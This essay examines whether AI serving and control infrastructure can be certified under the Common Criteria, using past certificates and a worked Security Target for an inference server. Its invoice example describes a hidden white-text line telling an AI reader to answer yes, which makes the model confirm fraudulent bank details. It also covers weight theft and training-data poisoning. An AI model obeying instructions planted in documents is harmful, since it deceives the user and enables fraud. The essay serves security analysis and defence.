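# Security certification of AI serving and control infrastructure under the Common Criteria

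## How a Common Criteria evaluation works, and what there is to certify around an AI model

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of IT products. A government office that buys a router cannot audit it and has little reason to rely on the vendor's word alone. So an independent laboratory examines the router against a written set of security claims, and a national authority issues a certificate if the router meets them. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard to 1994, when the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands merged an American, a Canadian and a European rulebook. Vendors have since used it for smart cards, operating systems, databases and firewalls.

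A commercial language model runs within infrastructure that includes servers, specialised processors, gateways, filters and logs. Whether this infrastructure can be certified under the Common Criteria depends on what an evaluation tests and what it assumes.

### The chain of a Security Target

Every part of an evaluation is based on the Security Target, a document the vendor writes for one product. The vendor first draws a boundary. Everything inside it is the target of evaluation, and everything outside, including the rest of the same product, is the operational environment. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), the draft of the standard's introductory part, allows the target to be a whole product, part of one, or several together. It warns against presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

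The security problem definition comes next. It starts from the assets, which are whatever the owner values, such as files, keys or a service that has to stay up. A threat is an adverse action by an agent on an asset. Organisational security policies are rules that the owner or a legislator imposes, whether or not any attacker has been identified. Assumptions are conditions that the vendor takes to be true of the product's surroundings.

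Suppose a small company puts a firewall between its office network and the internet. The asset is the payroll files on an office server. The threat is that somebody on the internet, with ordinary tools and no inside help, guesses the administrator's password, opens a path through the firewall and copies the files. The company's policy is to keep a record of every change to the firewall's rules for a year. The vendor assumes that the firewall is in a locked room, that its administrators are competent and honest, and that the office has no other connection to the internet.

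ISO/IEC says these assumptions are "not tested in any way" during the evaluation. Vendors may make assumptions only about the environment, not about the behaviour of the target itself, so they cannot earn a certificate by assuming that the target behaves as required. Evaluators can also object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product. However, a vendor who cannot obtain the evidence needed to evaluate a third-party component can place it in the environment and require the environment to provide a component that works as intended. A company that serves somebody else's AI model may be tempted to treat the model this way.

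The objectives state in plain language how the problem will be addressed, and the vendor divides them between the firewall and its environment. The firewall must authenticate every administrator, drop any traffic that no rule permits and record changes to the rules. The environment must supply the locked room, the honest staff, the single connection and a server that keeps the records for the year. Every objective must trace back to a threat, policy or assumption, and each of those needs at least one objective that addresses it. ISO/IEC lets the vendor counter a threat by removing it, making the attack harder, lowering its chance of success, or making sure that somebody detects it in time to act. This flexibility matters for any component that works most of the time but not always.

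The vendor then translates only the objectives for the product into functional requirements. Part 2 of the standard provides templates for these requirements in eleven classes, including audit, cryptography, user authentication and the protection of the security functions themselves. One template has a blank for the number of failed logins the product must detect and another for what the product does when that number is reached. The firewall vendor writes "3" in the first blank and writes in the second that the firewall locks the account. This standardized language makes two Security Targets comparable even when their writers think about security in quite different terms. Where no template fits, the vendor may define a new component, under rules that keep it in the same style.

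Assurance requirements, from Part 3, are about evidence. They set out what the vendor must hand over and what the evaluators must do before anyone should believe that the firewall meets its functional requirements. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, gives the purpose of each class, and five of them do most of the work on the product:

- Development (ADV): are the design documents, and at higher levels the source code, correct and complete?
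- Guidance (AGD): do the manuals lead an administrator to secure operation?
- Life cycle (ALC): does the developer protect and control the product while building, versioning and delivering it?
- Tests (ATE): do the security functions behave as the vendor specified?
- Vulnerability assessment (AVA): can the evaluators find a weakness that an attacker of a given strength, the "attack potential", could exploit?

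A further class (ASE) covers the Security Target itself, since a flaw there spoils everything that depends on it.

The Security Target contains an argument that if the product meets its functional requirements and the environment meets its objectives, the two together will counter the listed threats and enforce the listed policies. The laboratory checks this argument and gathers evidence that the product meets its requirements, but it assumes that the environment meets its objectives. If an office worker plugs in a mobile hotspot and a thief uses it to break in and steal the payroll files, that assumption is false, but everything in the certificate is still true. The process also doesn't derive the list of threats. ISO/IEC treats the problem definition as axiomatic, though it concedes that the usefulness of the result depends heavily on the definition's quality.

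### Who evaluates, and who accepts the result

In *SoK*, Patel (2026) surveys how evaluations go wrong, drawing on his own work as an evaluator at an accredited American laboratory. The vendor writes the Security Target and assembles the evidence. The laboratory sets up the product by following the vendor's manuals, runs the tests, looks for vulnerabilities and records a verdict for each work unit defined in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045. The national scheme's validators review the laboratory's technical report, and the scheme then certifies the product. The public can see the Security Target and a certification report, but not the technical report. The process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, an arrangement that security economists have long criticised.

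In one of Patel's examples of evaluation testing, a Security Target lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods that a device offers when it opens a secure connection). The evaluator tries each one and finds that the device supports only nine. The test is decisive because the list is finite and a correct device responds to the same offer in the same way every time.

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) recognise certificates issued in other member countries. Sun and colleagues counted 31 members as of March 2021, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them. According to CCRA's *Certified Products* (2024), members recognise evaluations up to EAL2, the second of the standard's seven assurance levels, together with requirements on how the vendor repairs flaws. The limit is EAL4 if the product conforms to a collaborative Protection Profile.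 A Protection Profile is a reusable set of requirements for a category of products, and a collaborative one comes from an international technical community endorsed by the arrangement. Other members need only treat a certificate above the applicable limit as EAL2. For instance, the Dutch company Fox-IT obtained an EAL7 certificate in 2023 for a data diode, a device that lets data through in one direction only. Its entry on the CCRA's list names no collaborative profile, so the arrangement only requires other members to treat it as EAL2. Certificates stay on the list for five years and then move to an archive unless the vendor has extended them. The European Union has its own scheme, EUCC, based on the same standard.

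The seven levels are ready-made packages of assurance requirements. At EAL1 the evaluators work from a basic specification of the product's interfaces and the manuals, run some tests of their own and survey known vulnerabilities. EAL2 adds a description of the design and the developer's own test evidence. At EAL4 the evaluators also examine source code, and Persson describes this as the highest level likely to be affordable for an existing product line. EAL6 and EAL7 require a formal (mathematical) model of the security functions. The level indicates how rigorously a product was evaluated, but not which security functions the evaluation covered. One vendor could take a product with two modest functional requirements to EAL5 while another takes a product with forty demanding ones to EAL2, so a buyer who compared only the levels would learn very little about which to prefer.

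Partly for that reason, the United States has given up the levels. Its scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), requires exact conformance. NIAP publishes a Protection Profile for each category of product, and every product in the category has to meet that profile, no more and no less. The profile also prescribes the test activities. Buyers can compare the products, and vendors cannot limit their claims to what their products do well. The drawback is rigidity. Patel mentions profiles that require local storage for audit records and appliances that have none. Redrafting the documents cannot fix that mismatch, so the evaluation either waits for new firmware or stops.

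The two approaches differ even more for a new kind of product. In a scheme that works by levels, the vendor of an inference server can write a Security Target from scratch and look for a laboratory, whereas under exact conformance somebody has to write the profile first. The standard now also allows multi-assurance evaluation, which applies different assurance requirements to different parts of one product, so a key store might get closer scrutiny than the software around it. This also depends on an existing set of profiles that sets the requirements for each part.

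The standard has just changed slightly. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fifth edition of Part 1, published in May 2026, lists revised terminology, adjusted rules for claiming conformance to packages of requirements, a more accurate treatment of modules that build on several profiles, and corrections. For Part 3, ISO/IEC (2026) lists revised terminology and the addition of a missing duty for developers who supply a formal model. The bigger changes, including the addition of exact conformance to the standard itself, date from 2022. Users still wanted the corrections, and in March CCUF (2026), the forum of Common Criteria users, complained that its members had to apply the 2022 text together with 263 pages of errata. That month, CCRA's *Publications* page still presented the 2022 version as the one to use.

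Neither list of changes mentions AI. But in its March 2026 liaison statement to the CCUF, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group in charge of the standard, reported on a study of cases that may not fit the concept of a target of evaluation as an IT product on the customer's own premises. The known cases include cloud services and AI. The group extended the study by six months, and one remedy it is considering is to redefine the target of evaluation.

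According to Patel, a certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target and by the common method, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. It does not mean that the product has no vulnerabilities, and it does not cover the next software version, a feature outside the boundary, or a setting that the manuals for the evaluated configuration rule out. A product can hold a certificate even if no evaluator looked at the features that customers use most. The result is fallible even inside the boundary. Researchers defeated one certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. The decision to put a product into service in a particular place is separate, and the certificate is only one input to it.

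### From request to reply

A request to a hosted language model usually takes much the same route in every deployment. A gateway checks the caller's key, applies usage limits and selects a version of the model. Software splits the text into tokens, the word fragments the model works with. A scheduler then groups the request with others, often from different customers, because an accelerator (a graphics processor or similar chip built for large matrix calculations) wastes much of its capacity if it handles one request at a time.

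The inference engine is the program that runs the model. It first loads the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, from a weight store into the accelerator's memory. When a prompt arrives, the engine processes all of it and then builds the reply one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. To save work, the engine keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the same memory, in a store called the key-value cache. The accelerator may therefore hold the weights, the developer's most valuable file, at the same time as data derived from the text of several unrelated users.

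Some model outputs request an action, such as searching a database, running a program or sending a message. The model cannot carry out these actions itself. It produces the request as text in an agreed format, and a tool gateway reads it, checks it against the permissions in force, supplies any credentials and carries out the action, often in an isolated environment. The result goes back to the model as input, and this loop may repeat many times before the caller gets an answer. If the tool gateway follows written rules and no action can bypass it, it is a mediator in the strict sense. An output filter examines the reply before it reaches the caller. Logs record the requests, actions and refusals, and the operator keeps some means of stopping the whole process.

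The serving infrastructure stores the model's weights and runs them. The control infrastructure consists of the permissions, gateways, filters, isolation, logs and stop mechanisms. Some parts, such as the gateway at the entrance, belong to both. A more important distinction for certification is between parts whose behaviour someone specified and parts whose behaviour came from training.

| Part | Main assets at stake | Ordinary or learned |
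|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Access to the model, customers' keys | Ordinary software |
| Scheduler | Separation of customers, availability | Ordinary software |
| Inference engine | Prompts, replies, weights in use | Ordinary software |
| Accelerator and its memory | Weights, key-value cache | Ordinary hardware and firmware |
| Weight store | Weights at rest | Ordinary storage with learned contents |
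| The model | Whatever its outputs can affect | Learned |
| Tool gateway | Credentials, outside systems | Ordinary if it follows written rules |
| Output filter | People and systems that receive the reply | Either, or a mixture |
| Logs and stop mechanism | Evidence, the operator's control | Ordinary software and hardware |

The division does not simply follow the boxes in a diagram, as the weight store shows. Encryption protects a file of weights just as it protects payroll records, and an evaluator can test it without knowing anything about neural networks. The ordinary software that runs a learned component can also be correct whatever the component produces. An inference engine may carry out every multiplication properly and keep each customer's data separate, yet still deliver a reply that no one should have received.

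The standard's vocabulary allows a vendor to treat the model as a threat agent. ISO/IEC's examples of threat agents include computer processes and accidents as well as hackers, and the standard covers risks from non-human activities. The vendor of a tool gateway could therefore write a threat, much like the one to the payroll files, in which the threat agent is the model, the asset is a customer's database and the adverse action is a deletion that nobody authorised.

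Certification is harder when a learned component is supposed to provide the protection. If a learned output filter is outside the evaluation boundary, its reliability becomes an untested assumption about the environment. To bring it inside, the vendor needs a functional requirement that states what the filter does, and a laboratory has to check that it does so. The laboratory could check the cipher suites against a list with a right answer for each entry, but nobody can list all the inputs to a filter that judges free text, and people may disagree about which replies it should have stopped.

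Can the ordinary components be certified in a way that remains meaningful when a model runs inside them? What can a Security Target require of the learned components?

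## What past certificates covered and missed: an AI firewall, a security chip and a separation kernel

In March 2025 the Swedish firewall maker Clavister (2025) announced that cOS Core 15, the software that runs its firewalls, had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. Clavister called the software "AI-powered" in the headline and described a new AI-based detector, which looks for anomalies on the device itself, as a major advancement of the release. Its chief executive, John Vestberg, said that the certificate validated the company's firewall technology, then praised the AI functions. Clavister later clarified that the AI functions are not part of the Security Target.

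The certificate had been accurate all along, and its entry in a public database, sec-certs' *Clavister cOS Core v15*, gives some idea of what the evaluation covered. The certificate applies to two builds of version 15.00.00, and the plus sign stands for one extra requirement, on how the vendor handles reported flaws. Judging by their labels, the threats concern access to the network, administrators' access and communications, bypass of the firewall, halts and failures, and actions that go undetected. The assumptions are a physically secure location, a single connection and a separate server for audit records, which would suit the small company's firewall described earlier.

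If an attacker sends malicious code through a connection that the Clavister firewall's rules permit, and the AI detector misses it, the claims in the Security Target are still true, because the firewall applied its rules, authenticated its administrators and kept its records. Those claims do not depend on how well the detector works, provided that it does not disturb the functions they cover. Whether a customer may switch such a detector on depends on the manuals. If the manuals require it to be off, a customer who turns it on has left the evaluated configuration. If they allow it to be on, the evaluators need some reason to believe that it cannot interfere with the rest of the firewall.

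Leaving a function out of an evaluation is not improper, and including this one would have required Clavister to state what the detector detects. But a buyer sees a product name and an assurance level, which don't show that the function was left out. Clavister's website displays an EAL4+ badge for "Clavister cOS Core 15", although the company has since issued two further versions, according to its *cOS Core 15.00.02 Release Notes*.

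Other vendors have limited their evaluations in stranger ways. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a certified network camera whose evaluation treated the network interface as always trusted, on the ground that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. It also cites an older analysis of a Windows version certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. Patel describes how a vendor can reach the same result gradually, by handing authentication to the customer's directory server, logging to another machine and so on, each time for a sensible reason, until the vendor claims very little for the product itself.

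### A flaw inside the boundary

Certificates have also missed problems in components that vendors included in the evaluation. The German chip maker Infineon supplied a software library that generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, on its security chips. The laboratories evaluated the library, and two of the chip certificates list it with its version number.

An RSA key pair starts from two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can factor the product back into the primes can compute the private key. Nobody knows a practical way to do this when the primes are properly random and large enough. CERT/CC's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017) reports that version 1.02.013 of the library left attackers with far fewer possibilities to search, so that they could feasibly factor keys of up to about 2048 bits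 using only the public key. The researchers who found the flaw called their attack ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack", after an older family of methods that recover a key from partial knowledge of its secret part.

The chip and its firmware held an EAL5+ certificate, and a module for personal computers built on the same technology held an EAL4+ certificate, according to the security company RSA's commentary *ROCA BLAMING INFINEON IS THE EASY WAY OUT* (2017). The flaw had been present since at least 2012, according to SC Magazine's *ROCA vulnerability threatens RSA encrypted devices on heels of KRACK scare* (2017), and SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw* reported that it affected millions of products.

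The evaluators missed the flaw because a key from the faulty library encrypts and decrypts correctly, so it passes a test of whether keys work. The fault was in how the library chose its primes, and it shows only as a statistical pattern across the library's output. Once the researchers knew the pattern, checking for it became easy. CRoCS's *ROCA*, the disclosure page of their research centre in Brno, advises owners to generate a key on the device and run a free tool on the public half. Evaluators had no such tool until somebody thought to look for the pattern. Under the method for vulnerability analysis, they search public sources, form hypotheses and test them, and Patel observes that the method contains no work unit for finding an unknown flaw. At lower levels the analysis considers only an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. That limit doesn't excuse the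 miss here, because the evaluations of these chips claimed resistance to attackers of high potential. SC Magazine UK's *ROCA the role of key generation and decrypting of private keys* (2017) points out that key generation is a mature function, of the sort that ought to get the closest scrutiny.

The certificates were also little help in finding out who was affected. In June 2017 an Austrian health-service provider sent a warning to all EU members that named two certified products. Janovsky and colleagues later found that the certificates of those two products refer to two Infineon chips, and that more than a hundred other certificates refer to the same chips. Estonia's national identity card is not among them because it used a different certified chip with the same library inside, so an investigator had to start from the library to find it. The Estonian government learned of the problem only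 in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote online with the card. It blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began replacing their digital certificates, as anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) recounts. Officials reported no evidence of identity theft.

Another such case followed ROCA. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports on an attack that extracts signature keys from security hardware through physical side effects of the computation. Some products certified by the German authority, the BSI, apparently had the weakness and met the criteria again only with updated software.

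Finding ROCA took expert cryptanalysis, whereas researchers defeated the certified PIN-entry device with little more than a small hole and a paperclip. Patel says the laboratory missed the PIN-entry attack because nobody there had hypothesised anything so simple. Both flaws escaped for a similar reason. Evaluators can test a device only against attacks that somebody has thought of, and the attack potential named in the certificate limits how much effort goes into thinking of others. Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson, the security researchers who made the PIN-entry case well known, also complained that the people who had to rely on the device could not see its certification report.

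### A kernel and its profile

INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel made by the American company Green Hills Software, shows how rigorous an evaluation can be when the product is small and its purpose narrow. A separation kernel divides one computer into partitions and lets data pass between them only where the configuration allows it, so that programs handling data classified at different levels can share a processor. In 2008 the American scheme certified INTEGRITY-178B at EAL6+ against a Protection Profile written for separation kernels in high-risk settings.

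The kernel is a good candidate for this treatment because its central claim can be stated exactly: a program in one partition cannot read or influence another except through a permitted channel. The claim doesn't depend on what the programs are or how they behave, and a mathematician can try to prove it about a model of the kernel. But a proof about the model doesn't by itself cover the running code. Janovsky and colleagues cite Beckert and others, who discuss the curious fact that the Common Criteria require formal verification of the specification at high levels but not of the implementation.

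The American authorities retired the profile in 2011 because they judged that conformance alone could not give enough confidence that a larger system containing such a kernel would protect national security information. Somebody still has to configure the partitions, supply sound hardware and decide which channels to allow. A wrong decision about a channel can expose the data even if the kernel does exactly what the vendor claimed.

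The separation kernel is the most encouraging of these precedents for AI infrastructure because an isolation claim that holds for any program in a partition also holds for one that runs a language model. But if the configuration permits a channel, the kernel cannot check whether the model should have sent a particular message through it.

### What five thousand certificates show

A buyer can't judge from a few famous failures whether certification helps overall. Janovsky and colleagues tried to find out from public records. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria portal, converted more than 10,000 accompanying documents to text, and used software to extract product names, requirements and references to other certificates. Another program matched each product to the US National Vulnerability Database by vendor, version and similarity of name. Two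 of the researchers checked the matches for 100 products by hand and found that 89% were right.

The program linked 88 of the active certificates (about 5%) and 274 of the archived ones (about 7%) to at least one known vulnerability. These shares are minimums, because it could match only 13% of all products to any entry in the database. The most common flaws are buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, followed by failures to check input and leaks of sensitive information, much as in open-source software.

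About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The other 41% were public before it, but some of them may already have been patched in the certified product. A vendor can patch a known flaw without changing the version number that the program matched, and it is often unclear from the public documents whether the vendor did.

Does a higher level go with fewer vulnerabilities? Hardly. The researchers used a rank correlation, which runs from −1, where a higher level always goes with fewer flaws, through 0 for no relation to +1 for the opposite. Between the evaluation assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities they found −0.02, which is indistinguishable from nothing. For severity the relation was clearer:

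| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management (capabilities) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Janovsky and colleagues call the relation with severity strong, though "moderate" would be fairer. The cause is unclear, since vendors who seek high levels may already be more careful and may sell simpler products. Oddly, orderly version tracking shows as strong a relation in the table as looking for weaknesses, which suggests that the requirements partly reflect how well a company is run.

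The study leaves smartcards, the category most relevant to ROCA, out of these calculations because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database. The researchers had found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the whole category, one of them ROCA. The figures therefore can't show whether the most demanding evaluations of security chips are worthwhile. The matching also counts a flaw against a certificate even if it is in a function that the Security Target leaves out. The researchers defend this as what users expect, which seems reasonable after the Clavister episode.

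Vendors make use of the difference. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates, which are documents that extend a certificate to small changes in a product. Each was issued after a vulnerability became known. In several cases, the vendor dismissed the vulnerability as outside the target of evaluation and gave its reasons in a non-public report. One vendor revised its manual so that a vulnerable feature, switched off by default, would stay off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that were public before its product was certified.

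### Who pays, and who could have prevented it

One explanation from security economics for disappointing certificates is that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Buyers cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a lenient one, since both end in the same certificate, so the vendor gains nothing by paying for thoroughness. A more thorough laboratory costs more, takes longer and finds more problems, and it may lose the customer to a less thorough one. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria made this argument in 2009, and Murdoch, Bond and Anderson extended it, using the PIN-entry device as their recurring example. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) repeats the charge that vendors may choose laboratories for "easy" evaluations. Janovsky and colleagues go further, writing that the arrangement gives laboratories an incentive to pass products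 that should fail.

Several checks limit this incentive to be lenient. Laboratories need accreditation, which they could lose by being reckless, and the national scheme reviews their work. Where a Protection Profile prescribes each test, a laboratory has little room for leniency about facts such as how many cipher suites a device supports. Janovsky and colleagues compared assurance levels but did not compare the products that different laboratories had passed, which would have been a more direct test of the theory. The incentive is real, but these sources don't measure how much harm it does.

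Patel's preprint offers a different sort of answer. He goes through an evaluation in the order in which the work happens and sorts what goes wrong into nine classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Where Patel places the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary includes parts nobody can document, or omits parts customers rely on | Product team |
| Profile conformance | The product lacks something the profile demands | Product team |
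| Requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its Security Target | Product team |
| Assurance evidence | Documents or test records cannot support a verdict | Product team, partly the laboratory |
| Cryptography | The vendor makes exact claims about components it did not build | Product team |
| Test coverage | Testing is thorough where it is easy and thin where it is hard | Product team |
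| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Evaluation model |
| Guidance | The manuals do not lead to the evaluated configuration | Product team |
| Drift | The product and its settings change after certification | Evaluation model |

Patel attributes seven of the nine to decisions that a product team controls, often made years before anyone called a laboratory. Test coverage is one example. When a device acts as a server, the evaluator's computer opens the connection and can vary every detail. When the device acts as the client, it has to open the connection itself, and many products give the evaluator no convenient way to make it do so. Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device. Other requirements concern what happens when a part fails, and if the vendor has provided no way to cause the failure, the laboratory may end up testing a specially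 modified build. The certificate doesn't mention these difficulties or how the laboratory worked around them.

Most of his remedies require little effort. The test activities in a Protection Profile are public, so a vendor can run them before the laboratory does. He estimates that one engineer with a spreadsheet can compare a product with the profile line by line in a week. He also wants each device to have a command that shows an administrator whether it is still in the evaluated configuration.

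This only partly answers the economists, and Patel doesn't present it as a refutation. He thinks incentives explain why nobody closes a gap, while his classes show where somebody could. His count also needs careful handling, because it comes from one evaluator who worked at one laboratory under the American scheme between 2019 and 2021. He makes no claim about how often each kind of failure occurs, so seven classes out of nine could account for most failures or for few of the ones that matter. One of his tests for including a failure was that a product team could have prevented it, so it is roughly to be expected that most failures on the list are preventable.

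The economists' case is strongest in vulnerability analysis, which Patel assigns to the evaluation model. He says this is the area furthest from his own hands-on work. The depth of the analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, and he grants that commercial pressure affects all of this when the vendor chooses the laboratory. ROCA and the PIN-entry device both fall under vulnerability analysis. He advises vendors to disclose every third-party component so that evaluators can search for known flaws by name, and to commission deeper attack testing separately if they expect capable attackers. Disclosure would not have helped with ROCA, because the chips' certificates already gave the library's name and version.

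## A worked Security Target for a language-model inference server

The makers of the INTEGRITY-178B kernel could state its central claim in one sentence. An inference server does more, and drafting a Security Target for one is one way to find out how much of its work fits the Common Criteria. The draft below is the author's own illustration. No vendor has submitted it to a laboratory, and a real one would be much longer and more precise.

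The threats and most of the requirements come from ETSI, one of three bodies the European Union officially recognises as makers of European standards. ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) lists sixteen threats to the machines that run AI models and twenty-one to the models, data and scripts on them. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), a technical specification published in May, sets requirements for such machines and reuses the older threat analysis unchanged.

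Suppose a vendor sells a server with several accelerators and the operating system, drivers, inference engine and gateway already installed. A hosting company buys it and rents capacity to two tenants, a clinic and an accounting firm. Both use the same model, which comes from a separate developer. The evaluation covers everything the vendor ships. The weights arrive later, and the draft treats them as user data, the standard's term for data a product holds on behalf of its users. This lets the vendor promise to protect the weights without promising anything about the model's behavior.

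| Threat | Objective for the server | Assumption about its surroundings | Requirements in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the weights | Only the inference engine can read them | The server is in a locked room, and the developer protects its own copy | Access control (FDP_ACC, FDP_ACF), stored-data confidentiality (FDP_SDC), trusted channel (FTP_ITC) |
| Somebody swaps the model | The server runs only weights that the developer has signed | The developer guards its signing key and signs the right file | Import with security attributes (FDP_ITC), stored-data integrity (FDP_SDI) |
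| One tenant learns another's data | No tenant can learn anything about another's prompts, replies or cache entries | Each tenant keeps its access key secret | Access control, clearing of reused memory (FDP_RIP), limits on illicit information flows (FDP_IFF) |
| An administrator acts without leaving a record | Every administrative action leaves a record that the administrator cannot change | The auditor does not collude with the administrators | Audit generation and storage (FAU_GEN, FAU_STG) |
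| A user's document contains hidden instructions | The reply follows the user's request and not the document's instructions | Users submit only harmless documents | None |

### The weights and the model file

ETSI describes an attacker who can steal the weights by reading them from storage or from memory while the model runs, recovering a carelessly deleted file, or taking the disk. Access control addresses an attacker who has an account on the server. To specify it using Part 2 of Common Criteria (2022), the catalogue of functional requirements, the vendor names a policy, lists the subjects, objects and operations it covers, and writes the rules. In this Security Target, the subjects are the engine, the administrators and the tenants, the object is the weight file, and only the engine may read it.

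A thief who removes hardware from the server doesn't need an account, so the draft adds a requirement for stored-data confidentiality. The template lets the vendor choose whether the protection applies to persistent memory, temporary memory or any memory, and this choice determines how much of the threat the certificate covers. If the vendor chooses persistent memory, it can encrypt the disk, and an evaluator can remove the disk and check that the weights file is unreadable. If it chooses any memory, the claim also covers the accelerator, which needs the weights in usable form, so the vendor has to rely on special hardware. The draft chooses persistent memory and assumes the server is in a locked room. A trusted channel protects the weights in transit from the developer.

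None of this stops a customer who sends the model many questions and trains a copy on the answers. ETSI includes model stealing among the attacks a detection service should look for, but its threat tables cover only theft from storage or memory.

In the second threat, an intruder replaces the model with a convincing fake or alters some of its parameters. The tenants may not notice, because the replies remain fluent. Two requirements in the catalogue suit this case well. The requirement for importing data with security attributes covers a file that arrives with a signature and a version number. It has a blank for additional import rules, where the vendor writes that the server rejects any file without a valid signature from the developer. Stored-data integrity then requires the server to monitor the file for errors. In the stronger version, the server must also act when it finds one, for instance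 by taking the model out of service. An evaluator can test this by changing one bit of the file and checking how the server responds.

The signature shows that the file is the one the developer released. If somebody poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model and the server will correctly accept it. ETSI lists tampering with training data as a separate threat, but no requirement on this server can counter it, because it happens before the file arrives.

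### The neighbour and the administrator

Leakage between tenants corresponds to what ETSI calls a lateral attack, in which someone uses a resource they are allowed to use, such as a virtual machine, to reach another user's. On this server the clinic and the accounting firm share the accelerators' memory, including the key-value cache. The obvious requirement is residual information protection, which makes the old content of released memory unavailable to the next user. An evaluator can test this by sending a distinctive phrase as the clinic and ending the session, then, as the accounting firm, claiming the same memory and searching it for traces of the phrase. Access control covers cache entries still in use, since the vendor can write a rule that a tenant may read only its own. The server recognises tenants by their access keys, so it will treat anyone who steals the clinic's key as the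 clinic.

The administrator is harder to treat as a threat, because Security Targets usually assume that administrators are honest. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), which covers servers, assumes that administrators act in the organisation's interest and includes deleting audit data among their management functions. That assumption removes the threat of a dishonest administrator on paper. ETSI, by contrast, describes insiders who give themselves extra permissions and attackers who tamper with the system clock to put the log out of order and hide what they did. It also requires the log service to be able to restrict what administrators can do to AI-related logs.

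The draft therefore divides the role. An auditor, who has no account on the server, runs a second machine that receives the records. The server sends each record before it carries out the action, and refuses the action if the second machine does not confirm receipt. The audit requirements let the vendor list the events to record, and ETSI's examples, such as a change to the model's parameters or the deletion of a model file, are a reasonable start. The hosting company then has to trust only that its auditor and its administrators do not collude. An evaluator can carry out every action on the list and look for the record. Somebody with full control of the operating system might still find an action that isn't on the list, or stop the logging software, so the evaluator also has to check who can obtain such control.

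### Instructions in an invoice

An accountant uploads a supplier's invoice, pastes in the bank details her firm has on file, and asks the model whether the two match. They don't, because a fraudster has changed the bank details on the invoice. He has also added a line in white type at the bottom telling any AI model that reads it to answer yes. The model answers yes, and the firm pays the fraudster.

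In the draft, the threat and the objective are both easy to write. The threat agent is the fraudster, the asset is the accountant's reply, and the adverse action is changing that reply. It is harder for the vendor to find a functional requirement that expresses the objective.

Access control doesn't help, because the accountant was allowed to submit the invoice and receive the reply. The vendor can't forbid information to flow from the invoice to the reply, since the accountant asked for exactly that. Stored-data integrity doesn't help either, because nobody altered the file after she uploaded it. The requirement on imported data is more promising, because the server could label the invoice as untrusted, and Common Criteria has a template for binding such labels to the data. But some component has to apply a rule based on the label, and the model processes the invoice and the accountant's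 question together in a single calculation.

The catalogue's audit class includes components for detecting anomalies and for recognising attacks by simple or complex heuristics. The vendor could complete one of these components with a list of suspicious phrases, and an evaluator could check the list as easily as Patel checked his twelve cipher suites, but the fraudster would then reword his line to avoid the listed phrases.

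The vendor could instead write its own requirement, and even a new assurance requirement to go with it, as Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) makes clear. It might require the server to ensure that instructions in a document don't affect the reply. But on another day the accountant may upload a form that says to give all amounts in euros, and she will want the model to comply. The requirement is phrased correctly, but an evaluator can't tell from it which instructions the model should ignore. The later discussion of learned components explains why this is so hard to fix.

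The vendor's remaining option is to make an assumption about the environment. It could assume, as in the last row of the table, that users submit only harmless documents. Evaluators ought to reject this as unrealistic, since people use such a server largely to deal with documents they haven't read.

### What ETSI requires, and what a laboratory could test

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The 2023 report contained only recommendations, some of which ETSI turned into requirements in the specification. These include secure boot, in which the machine checks its firmware and software as it starts, and the ban on remote access with root (unrestricted administrative) privilege.

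| Provision | Verb | What a laboratory could do with it as written |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | shall | Alter the firmware and see whether the machine refuses to start it |
| No remote access with root privilege | shall | Try to log in |
| Each tenant stays within its accelerator quota | shall | Ask for more than the quota |
| Support for checking the model's integrity before use | should | Alter the file and try to run it |
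| Nobody can modify log data once recorded | should | Try to change a record from each kind of account |
| A tenant has difficulty inferring that another exists | should | Try known methods, with no measure of "difficult" |
| Processing withstands denial of service "under various conditions" | should | Little, until somebody lists the conditions |
| Isolation of "prompt, data and reasoning" against injection | should | Check the channels that lead to the model, but not what happens inside it |
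| Nobody can infer sensitive data from the model's outputs | should | No decisive test |

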